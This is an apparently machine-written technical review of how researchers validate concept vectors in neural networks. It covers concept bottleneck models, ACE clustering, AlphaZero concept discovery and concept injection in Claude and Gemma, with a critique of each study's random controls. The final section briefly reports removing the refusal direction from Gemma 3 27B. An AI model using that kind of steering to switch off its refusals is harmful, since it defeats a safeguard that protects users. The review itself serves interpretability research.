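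Adding classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements provided another test with a known answer, this time involving position. For that class, vectors for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often didn't differ significantly from the null score. This result matches the class rule and suggests that an analyst can use a vector's dependence on position as well as guard against it.

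### Random directions in bottleneck models

Concept vectors can also be part of a model. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each of $K$ named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In a post-hoc version, the analyst keeps an existing network frozen, learns concept vectors in one of its layers, and trains a small classifier on the dot products between these vectors and the layer's activations. High accuracy in such a model is not enough to show that the vectors capture the named concepts.

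Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept vectors with random directions of length one, freezing them, and training only the final classifier. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, as well as bird photographs and Elements. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with learned concepts were only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

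Random directions work because together they preserve the information in the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 5), and two "concepts" have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The concept scores are 5.8 and −0.6. Neither score means anything to a person, but a classifier can recover the first activation as 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 3 and the second as 0.8 × 5.8 − 0.6 × (−0.6) = 5. It can therefore make the same predictions as a classifier that uses the original activations.

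In general, let the activations vary only within an *m*-dimensional subspace of the layer, with an orthonormal basis in the columns of a matrix $U$. If the random directions are the rows of $P$, the concept scores are $c = Pa$, and when there are at least *m* of them, the activations are almost surely

$$a = U(PU)^{+}c$$

where $(PU)^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by $PU$. So a bottleneck may need far fewer random directions than the layer has activations, provided that the activations vary in relatively few dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random scores, and its error fell as they added directions. This fits the explanation.

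Many recent concept bottleneck models take their concepts from a list of words and use a vision-language model, which places pictures and text in a common space, to decide how well each word fits a picture. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the list, as a control, with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with terms from Roman law. On ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the models still had an accuracy above 85 per cent, and replacing relevant concepts with random strings barely changed their accuracy.

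Their explanation is that two linear steps in a row amount to one. If $W_c$ computes the concept scores from the activations and $W_f$ computes the class logits from the scores, then

$$W_f W_c\,a = Wa$$

with $W = W_f W_c$, which is an ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept set at all. This goes slightly too far, because $W$ can use only combinations of the $K$ concept directions. With five concepts, the choice would matter a good deal. With several hundred, it may not, which agrees with the rising curves for random directions.

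As a remedy, they add a nonlinear step to the computation of the concept scores, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. They write that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but predictions already passed through the concept scores, with no guarantee that the scores measured the concepts they were named after. A nonlinear step may make accuracy depend more on the concept set, but it doesn't supply this guarantee. Schmalwasser and colleagues' reconstruction argument even allows for a reversible nonlinear function after the random projection, if the final classifier is flexible enough to undo it.

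Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to compare concept lists before training a model. They convert a picture's similarities to all $K$ words in a list into shares that sum to 1, then compute the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few words dominate. On two data sets, relevant words gave lower entropy than irrelevant ones. This can rule out a useless list, but it relies on the vision-language model's scores for how well each word fits. The largest possible entropy is the logarithm of $K$, so the comparison is fair only between lists of about the same length.

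### Learned directions and reference directions

On Elements, Schmalwasser and colleagues could examine the concept vectors themselves as well as accuracy. Using single-object images in 36 classes, they compared each learned vector with a reference direction for the same concept. They call the reference directions the ground truth, but these are also learned vectors, trained on the full set of task images with correct labels. A high similarity therefore means that a vector agrees with one learned under ideal conditions.

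They also replaced the trained final classifier with a fixed rule that assigns each combination of true concepts to its class. The rule can't reconstruct the activations or learn to compensate for bad concept scores. The vectors in the first four rows below come from correctly labelled concept images of different kinds, and those in the other four come from task images with imperfect labels.

| Source of the concept vectors | Cosine with reference | Concept accuracy on task images | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
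|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
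| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifiers reach 99 or 100 per cent in every row, so the usual accuracy doesn't reveal differences in concept quality among the eight models. With labels from Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, the fixed rule gets only 4 per cent right, compared with 3 per cent expected from guessing.

Concept accuracy also needs a baseline. The 36 classes combine three colours, four shapes and three textures, so each object has three of the ten concepts, and a detector that always predicts "absent" is right 70 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent accuracy on visually different images is only 7 points above that baseline, although the same vectors were 98 per cent accurate on concept images of their own kind. In TCAV, concept pictures often come from a different collection than the class pictures, so high held-out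 accuracy on the concept pictures doesn't show that the vector works on pictures of a class such as zebras.

The cosine similarities are harder to interpret. Vectors from images in which all objects share the concept had a similarity of 0.97 to the reference, but their concept accuracy was 70 per cent, the same as always predicting "absent". These vectors probably had the right direction but the wrong threshold, because a single red object produces a weaker response along the vector than several do. The near-perfect result of the fixed rule supports this. TCAV doesn't use the threshold, so such a vector would still work well for it.

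By contrast, the vectors from labels with random errors were almost perpendicular to the reference directions, but they detected the concepts with 98 per cent accuracy. This is possible when some activations hardly vary. If every picture has the same second activation, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 50) separate the pictures equally well, although their cosine similarity is only 0.02. But with a gradient of (1, −1), the first has a TCAV sensitivity of 1 and the second, before scaling, a sensitivity of −49. So a vector can detect a concept almost perfectly and still give the wrong sign if it includes a direction that affects the logit but in which the pictures don't differ.

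All four sets of imperfect labels gave similarities between 0.02 and 0.05, while concept accuracy ranged from 56 to 98 per cent. The low similarity therefore doesn't distinguish good labels from bad ones, and it may come partly from the training method these models share.

The kind of labelling error matters more than the number. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but errors that depend on the picture's content do not. If a labelling system reports a boat whenever a picture contains water, for example, the resulting vector detects water. Collecting concept pictures from a search engine carries the same risk.

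Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check that needs no concept labels on the task images. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the concept pictures from the task pictures and computes $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$ from its error rate $\epsilon$. The result is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. A large value means that vectors learned from one set may fail on the other. Across pairs of Elements image sets, the correlation between this value and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. The pairs included sets matched with themselves, for which both numbers are close to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

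### What task accuracy can validate

High accuracy in a bottleneck model shows that the concept scores together retain enough information for the task. It doesn't show that any one score measures the concept it is named after, since random directions also give high accuracy. Accuracy is more informative when the analyst reports it next to the accuracy of random directions, with the same $K$ and the same kind of final classifier. If the chosen concepts give clearly higher accuracy, that suggests they contribute something. Their names may still be wrong, because a vector called "beak" could help the model by detecting water.

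The inference about red triangles has the same weakness, because many different sets of clues could produce perfect accuracy on the test images. A failure is often more informative. When the fixed rule's accuracy falls to 21 per cent while the trained classifier's stays at 100 per cent, the concept scores can't have the meaning that the rule assumes. But the fixed rule requires people to know how concepts determine classes, and they seldom do outside synthetic data.

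### A causal check

Changing the concept in the input, with everything else held the same, gives a more direct answer. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(x) \mid do(C=1)] - E[f(x) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The *do* notation means that someone intervenes to add or remove the concept, rather than selecting pictures that happen to have or lack it.

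The distinction matters when concepts are correlated. In the example of networks A and B, each image has one object, only triangles can be red, and $f$ is 1 when the network answers "triangle". Both networks answer "triangle" for all red objects and for a quarter of the others, so comparing the two groups gives a difference of 0.75 for both networks. Repainting the objects never changes network A's answer, so its causal effect is 0. Network B answers "triangle" for every object when all are painted red, but only for the third that are triangles when none are red, so its effect is 0.67. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two networks, while accuracy, the ordinary "red" score and the simple comparison do not.

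Photographs are hard to repaint, unlike synthetic images. When nobody can edit the concept directly, Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and generates images from it. They use it to produce versions of an image with and without the concept, and report that their estimates come close to the true effect on several image data sets. But if the autoencoder's training images contain only red triangles, it may also draw a triangle when asked for "red", and the estimate will again mix the two concepts. The analyst therefore has to check that the edited images differ only in the intended concept.

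Human edits avoid some of this trouble. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into scenes and removed them again, and the *CEBaB* benchmark uses restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the service. Such edits are expensive, and someone still has to decide what belongs to the concept. If an editor removes the sea from a picture of a beach, for example, it is unclear whether the boats should stay.

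A causal effect and a TCAV score can also disagree without either being wrong. The causal effect describes a complete change in the input, while TCAV uses a tiny step in one layer. If a network is already certain of its answer, adding stripes may barely change the probability even though the zebra logit has a clear slope in the stripe direction. The comparison works best when both are measured on the same logit and some of the concepts are known to have zero causal effect. If one of those concepts scores far from the null, its vector probably represents something else as well.

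## How are machine-discovered concepts checked against known human concepts?

Analysts who learn a vector from pictures of stripes know what it should respond to, but an algorithm that searches a network for concepts by itself returns a direction or a group of similar examples, with no label to check it against. Researchers therefore test the algorithm on cases where they know the answer. A good algorithm should recover concepts that people already understand (positive controls) and reject random ones (negative controls). Been Kim co-wrote three studies of this kind, one on photographs and two on chess.

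### Concepts made from pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the patch-clustering method mentioned earlier, and applied it to 100 randomly chosen classes of Inception V3, with 50 pictures per class. ACE cuts each picture at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures, which makes 7,250 segments per class. It enlarges each segment, runs it through the network and records its activations in a late layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters by moving 25 centres until each is the average of the segments nearest to it. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures. A patch of grass behind one police van, for example, can yield many similar segments without being typical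 of police vans.

The last step is the TCAV test, which Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe as a comparison with random concepts. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents an interactive tool built on ACE, describes the test as a way to filter out meaningless clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues report TCAV scores but do not describe a significance test against random segments.

Clusters could pass such a test even when the data contain no natural groups, because clustering itself creates groups that differ from random samples. Suppose one activation is normally distributed and k-means splits the segments into two clusters. The upper cluster's mean lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean. With 50 segments from that cluster and 50 random ones, a t-test on this activation would typically give a $t$ of about 4.8, which is highly significant. A fairer control would run the same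 clustering on segments from randomly mixed classes and apply the TCAV test to those clusters.

ACE can also miss distinctions that people find obvious. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that resizing discards scale, but in a factory the size of a hole may determine whether a part is defective.

### Asking people about the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues used hand-labelled concepts as a positive control in their first human study. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. Half of the 30 scored questions used ACE's concepts and half used concepts from Broden. Participants answered 99 per cent of the ACE questions and 97 per cent of the Broden questions correctly, against 17 per cent expected from guessing. People therefore find ACE's clusters coherent, but both scores are too close to 100 per cent to show which kind of concept is more coherent.

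In the second study, 30 participants saw four segments from a cluster and four random segments from the same class, and chose which group was more meaningful. They chose the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time. Similar segments may look more meaningful than unrelated ones regardless of what they show, so this result adds little to the first study's.

The participants also described each chosen group in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 per cent of the answers. This is better evidence that the clusters have a shared meaning, but the participants weren't asked to name the Broden concepts, which would have shown how much agreement to expect.

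People's agreement about a cluster doesn't show that the network uses it, so Ghorbani and colleagues also edited pictures to add or remove concepts. On 1,000 new pictures, the five highest-scoring concepts alone restored about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing them caused errors on more than 80 per cent of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. As a useful control, they also added and removed concepts in random and reverse order, but this doesn't account for how much of the picture each concept covers.

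They also pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still named the right class more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Some of the concepts ACE discovered were surprising but easy to verify. The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected contained a jersey. Others were harder to interpret. ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and it's unclear whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering split one concept into three.

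*ConEx* starts from text descriptions such as "yellow beak", so its concepts already have labels, and uses a segmentation model to find matching regions. It then checks each concept vector by measuring its average cosine similarity to the activations of new segments that show the concept, and to the gradient of the class logit. The first average includes no segments without the concept, so a vector that also matches many other things could score well. The second is higher for vectors that raise the class logit, so an accurate vector for a concept the network doesn't use would score poorly.

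### Known concepts in a chess network

Chess offers better positive controls because programmers have already written many human concepts as exact functions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and the expected result (the value). The concepts included terms the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to rate positions, such as material and king safety, and 116 functions the researchers wrote, such as one that checks whether a player has both bishops.

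For each concept, layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from the layer's activations. They trained the probes for most concepts on 100,000 positions from human games, and those for the rarest concept on 50,363, then tested them on a separate 30,000 positions. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probes by $r^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, they used accuracy, rescaled so that 50 per cent counted as zero.

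Three baselines help interpret these scores. A probe on the raw board shows how much of the concept is available before the network processes the board. A probe on the untrained network shows how much of the score comes from spreading the board over thousands of random features alone. A probe trained on random labels shows whether the fitting procedure alone can produce a good score, and it scored zero everywhere.

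Many concepts scored low on the raw board and in the untrained network. Their scores stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly through the first ten or so blocks of layers. This is strong evidence that training made those concepts easier to read from the activations. The researchers also repeated the analysis on a second training run.

A probe may match a known concept poorly because the network has learned a slightly different concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score and found 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such exchanges because its search may stop halfway through one, whereas Stockfish extends its search until the exchange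 is over. If so, AlphaZero's concept of a good position differs slightly from Stockfish's.

The probes show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The probes also mostly describe the earlier layers, since scores for many concepts level off or fall later in the network. When the researchers decomposed the activations without labels, most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

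### Learning a vector from inequalities

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people don't yet have. Their method doesn't fit a probe. For a known concept, it looks for a vector whose dot product is at least as high for every position with the concept as for every position without it:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z^+ \geq v \cdot z^-$$

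Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the activations of positions with and without the concept, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Minimising this sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. The solver must therefore have used an extra condition, such as requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1, but the 2023 paper doesn't state one.

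To find new concepts, the method replaces human labels with AlphaZero's own search. Before moving, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and records how often it visited each one and how good it looked. The method treats the chosen continuation as the positive example and clearly worse ones as negative examples. It requires the inequality to hold at each step, or the reverse inequality for concepts that the chosen line avoids. The activations in the main layer have 16,384 entries, but a single position supplies few inequalities, so the solver can usually find a vector whether or not one idea explains AlphaZero's choice.

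### Accuracy on known chess concepts

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on human concepts and measured how often the inequalities held for new positions. A random direction would satisfy them about half the time. In the table, layer 19 is the last layer that the policy and value share, layers 20 and 21 lead to the value, and layer 23 leads to the policy.

| Known concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
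|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a piece | 99% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Stockfish terms | 76% | 75% | 73% | 77% |
| Strategic themes | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Openings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Individual opening lines | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Each piece concept used 100 positions containing the piece and 100 made by removing it. About ten training examples were often enough for nearly full accuracy. This is an easy test because the raw board already shows which pieces are present. The study doesn't report McGrath and colleagues' baselines for its own vectors, so high accuracy here shows that the method can extract available information, but not that the network computed it.

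The strategic themes, such as "open files" and "king activity", are closer to what the method has to discover. Each of the 14 themes had 100 positions, and the method again contrasted AlphaZero's chosen line with a worse one. But a direction that encodes how good a player's position is could satisfy many of these inequalities for every theme, at least on that player's turns. The paper doesn't report testing each theme's vector on the other themes' positions, which would show whether the vectors are specific to their themes.

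Scores for individual Stockfish terms vary widely around the average. Of the 96 terms in the appendix, 44 reach at least 90 per cent in layer 19, but 14 are at or below 50 per cent. Some of the low scores are probably correct. The three terms for imbalance between the players' pieces score only 50 to 60 per cent, and McGrath and colleagues also found that a probe couldn't recover imbalance from the last shared layer.

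Other failures may come from the labels. Three endgame terms for queens and three for space have the same four scores: 30, 30, 40 and 30 per cent. This would happen if Stockfish gave these terms the same value in every position. The "top 5 per cent" used as positive examples would then be arbitrary, and the six terms would be accidental negative controls. Three more terms score 0 per cent in layer 19, which is worse than guessing. One of them, a term for White's king safety, scores 100 per cent in the other three layers. A technical fault seems a more likely cause of the 0 per cent scores than a missing concept.

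Schut and colleagues also tested whether the strategic vectors influence AlphaZero's moves. They replaced the activations $z$ with

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}v$$

and counted how often the policy's top move solved the puzzle. Some settings improved performance, and vectors with higher test accuracy helped more. However, the best $\beta$ was only 0.01. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a concept vector just 1 per cent as long as what remains. Shrinking the activations might change the move by itself, so the experiment needs a run with $\beta = 0$ and another with a random vector. The link with accuracy is some evidence for the vectors, since the shrinking is the same for all of them.

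### From known concepts to new ones

Testing a procedure on known human concepts estimates how often it finds a concept that is there, but not how often it returns a vector when there is no concept to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate vectors represent real concepts, and the checks pass 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the meaningless ones. Then 45 real concepts and about 48 meaningless vectors pass, so a vector that passes is slightly more likely to be meaningless than real. If the checks passed only 1 per cent of the meaningless vectors, about 83 per cent of the vectors that pass would be real. Estimating the pass rate for meaningless vectors requires putting random controls through the whole procedure.

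Known concepts may also be easier to find than new ones, because people chose concepts they could describe or write as functions, and labelled examples define the contrast. A concept that people have never noticed might depend on several features in a way that no single direction captures. The positive controls are still useful, since a method that failed on open files would deserve little trust on anything subtler, but each new vector needs its own evidence.

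### Teaching another network

Schut and colleagues obtained that evidence by teaching. If a vector represents useful knowledge, examples chosen with it should help a weaker player solve new examples of the same kind, even if nobody has named the concept.

For each vector, they selected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the inequalities. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

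A student can improve simply because its teacher plays better. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) control for this by teaching one student with the concept's positions and another with random positions from AlphaZero's games, then testing both students on each kind. In the examples shown, the student taught with the concept's positions did better on new positions of the same kind. The appendix to the 2023 version describes a second control, which uses random vectors to select the teaching positions.

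The concept-taught students also did better on random positions, so the selected positions may be good teaching material in general, perhaps because AlphaZero's preference in them is unusually clear. The 2023 version reports that the advantage was larger on a concept's own positions, which is the best evidence for a specific concept.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. Schut and colleagues give that figure together with the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many vectors failed for lack of a suitable student and how many because the teaching didn't work. They also don't report what share of random vectors would have passed, the rate missing from the calculation above.

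### Testing whether a concept is new

A teachable concept may already be familiar to people. Schut and colleagues searched for complex ideas in positions where the final AlphaZero disagreed with a version 75 Elo points weaker. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. The raw boards spanned about the same number, 728 and 730, so greater variety in the positions themselves doesn't explain the gap.

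For each concept vector, they measured how well the first *k* main directions from each collection could reconstruct it:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error with human directions} - \text{error with AlphaZero directions}$$

They kept a vector only if this difference was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original vectors passed both filters.

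The novelty score favours AlphaZero because the method learned the vectors from AlphaZero's games. A familiar concept learned from the same games might pass as novel too, and scoring known concepts this way would test that. Human games are also an incomplete record of human knowledge, since players may understand ideas they rarely get to use.

To interpret the new concepts, Schut and colleagues built a graph that links concepts occurring in the same positions. They included only human concepts whose vectors were more than 90 per cent accurate in the earlier validation. But the graph contains 29 per cent of all possible links, an average of about 228 outgoing links per concept. With so many neighbours, a researcher can easily find some that fit a plausible description.

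### Teaching grandmasters

The final test used four of the world's best chess players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never named the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed wrong reasoning.

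| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If we treat the concepts as independent, however, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. In the best case, the p-value is about 0.02, so the improvement is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

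What the players learned is also unclear. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. In another puzzle for the same concept, it prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The journal version acknowledges that what the two have in common may not be clear. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

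Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They consider this less likely for top players, who look for such moves anyway. The study can't rule this out because it has no control like the random positions used to teach the student networks. Since the players studied different concepts, each could also have solved puzzles from concepts that only the others had studied. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have suggested that the players learned those concepts, rather than just benefiting from practice or a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

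## Which random controls are used for concept vectors in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Researchers can make a concept vector from a single prompt, so they can test hundreds of concepts by adding each vector to the activations and seeing how the model's output changes. A large change may not be caused by the vector's meaning, so researchers use several kinds of random control to check whether it is.

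### Vectors made from words

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for 50 randomly chosen words. Lindsey recorded the activations $a_c$ at the last token before the model's reply and subtracted the average over other words. With a set $B$ of baseline words, the vector for concept $c$ is

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} a_b$$

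*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies this method to 500 words in Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 100 common nouns as the baseline. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* that the subtraction is necessary because the activations of all words share a large component, which otherwise dominates any comparison. For example, if "garlic" has activations (10, 1) and "silk" has (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. After subtracting a baseline of (10, 0) from both, it is −1.

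The result is again a contrast with a reference set, so its meaning depends on the baseline words. If these are mostly concrete nouns, the vectors for "justice" and "irony" will both partly encode the difference between abstract and concrete words.

This kind of vector doesn't vary between runs, because the same prompt always gives the same activations. But it comes from a single example of the concept, so it may reflect the wording of the prompt or the token at which the researcher reads the activations. Wybitul and colleagues read them at the word itself, because in early layers the activations at later tokens don't yet contain much information about that word.

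Other methods use more text. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts such as "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything" and takes the main direction of the differences. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 64 pairs of passages per concept. For broad topics, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) trains on 1,000 sentences that experts labelled as relevant or irrelevant to a topic such as the environment. This approach comes closest to the original TCAV method.

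Two of these studies also check that adding the vector makes the model talk about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' "cat" vector passes this check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* excludes "xylophones" because the vector for that concept fails it.

This check matters because a vector can separate texts with a concept from texts without it, yet suppress the concept when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such inverted vectors and a way to identify them and flip their signs, which improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. An inverted vector could pass every random control below, since it outperforms random labels at detection and may well have a larger effect than a random direction.

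### What each control rules out

| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The labels that a classifier learns from | The classifier memorises its examples |
| Random direction of equal length | The vector's direction | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| Unrelated concept | The word or texts behind the vector | Any concept vector has the effect |
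| Untrained network | The weights | The input or the architecture alone produces the result |

Each control can rule out only one of the four explanations. For example, a classifier that does much better on real labels than on random ones may do equally well in an untrained network.

### Random labels

Random labels became a well-known control through *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang published in 2019. Their probes predicted properties such as a word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps it wherever it occurs. "River" might always be class 7. Since the labels have no meaning, the probe can only learn them by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

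$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the network. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of the language model ELMo had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second, but substantially lower selectivity.

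Rubin, Timmel and colleagues use a simpler version of this control in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They add a vector to the activations of one of nine numbered sentences and train a probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they shuffled the labels and 11.1 per cent for guessing.

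Shuffling labels trial by trial is a narrower check than Hewitt and Liang's task. A probe may memorise the shuffled labels, but this can't help it on held-out trials, so its accuracy should fall to chance unless information leaks from the training trials to the test trials. Hewitt and Liang's task measures a probe's capacity to memorise, because the same words occur in the training and test sets with the same labels, so memorising them raises test accuracy.

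A difference-of-means vector involves no classifier that could memorise labels. For these vectors, the more useful controls concern the direction itself.

### Random directions of the same length

Much of the 2026 evidence on random directions comes from concept injection. A researcher adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations $h$ while the model reads a prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

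In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that the researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. At the best layer and an injection strength of $\alpha = 2$, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported one in the 100 trials without an injection.

Any large enough change to the activations might make the model report something unusual, so the random control vector has to be as long as the concept vector. Lindsey found that random vectors produced no reports until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. At that length, the model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. These random vectors had less effect than concept vectors at strength 2, even though they were about four times as long.

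The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, however. Lindsey counted a concept trial as a success only if the model also named the concept, and a random vector has no correct name. If trials with wrong names had also counted towards the 20 per cent, the gap would have been at least as large. With 100 trials, the true rate for random vectors could plausibly be from 5 to 16 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a larger and more closely matched test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. For each of nine concepts and ten random seeds, they drew a random direction and scaled it to the concept vector's length in every layer where they added it. They measured how much adding each type of vector raised the probability of "yes" when the prompt asked about an injection. Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, concept vectors raised it by 21.1 percentage points and random ones by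 0.24. In one version, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, but concept vectors raised it by 45.1.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to interpretable concept directions. The first half of their case is strong, since the length of the vector clearly can't explain the result. But concept vectors differ from random directions in more than meaning. In Gemma 3 27B, each vector has 5,376 entries, and the cosine similarities between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. For the 500 concept vectors, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. Random vectors would show a spread that wide if they all lay in a space of only

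$$\frac{1}{0.281^2 + 0.032^2} \approx 12.5$$

dimensions. Real concept vectors aren't confined to so small a space, but they clearly favour a few directions. A random direction of the same length would have only about 5 per cent of its length in a 12.5-dimensional space. A later layer might respond to any large change along the directions that words usually vary in, whether or not it stood for a concept. A harder control would draw random vectors with the same pattern of variation as the concept vectors.

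Lindsey tested negated concept vectors. The negative of the "garlic" vector, for example, has the same length as the original and lies along the same line, but has no clear meaning. At strength 4, negated vectors were about as effective as the originals at getting the model to report an injection, and the words the model named followed no pattern. This suggests that a vector doesn't need to be meaningful for the model to report an injection, though it presumably does for the model to name the right concept.

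Concept vectors of the same length can also differ in how effective they are. In Gemma 3 27B, concepts produced a report in 38.2 per cent of trials on average, but 55 of the 500 concepts did so at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 never did. The vectors' lengths varied by about a fifth, and longer vectors were, if anything, slightly less effective. Because concepts vary so much, a study that compares random directions with only a handful of concepts may get very different results depending on which concepts it chooses.

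The same control works when researchers remove a direction instead of adding one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it from Gemma 3 27B at strength 2 raised the rate of correct reports of an injection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the rate of false reports from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In five models, removing a random direction of matched magnitude brought no improvement in most settings. The magnitude also has to match here because the component of a 5,376-entry activation vector along a random direction is typically only about 1.4 per cent of the vector's length, and removing it would change almost nothing.

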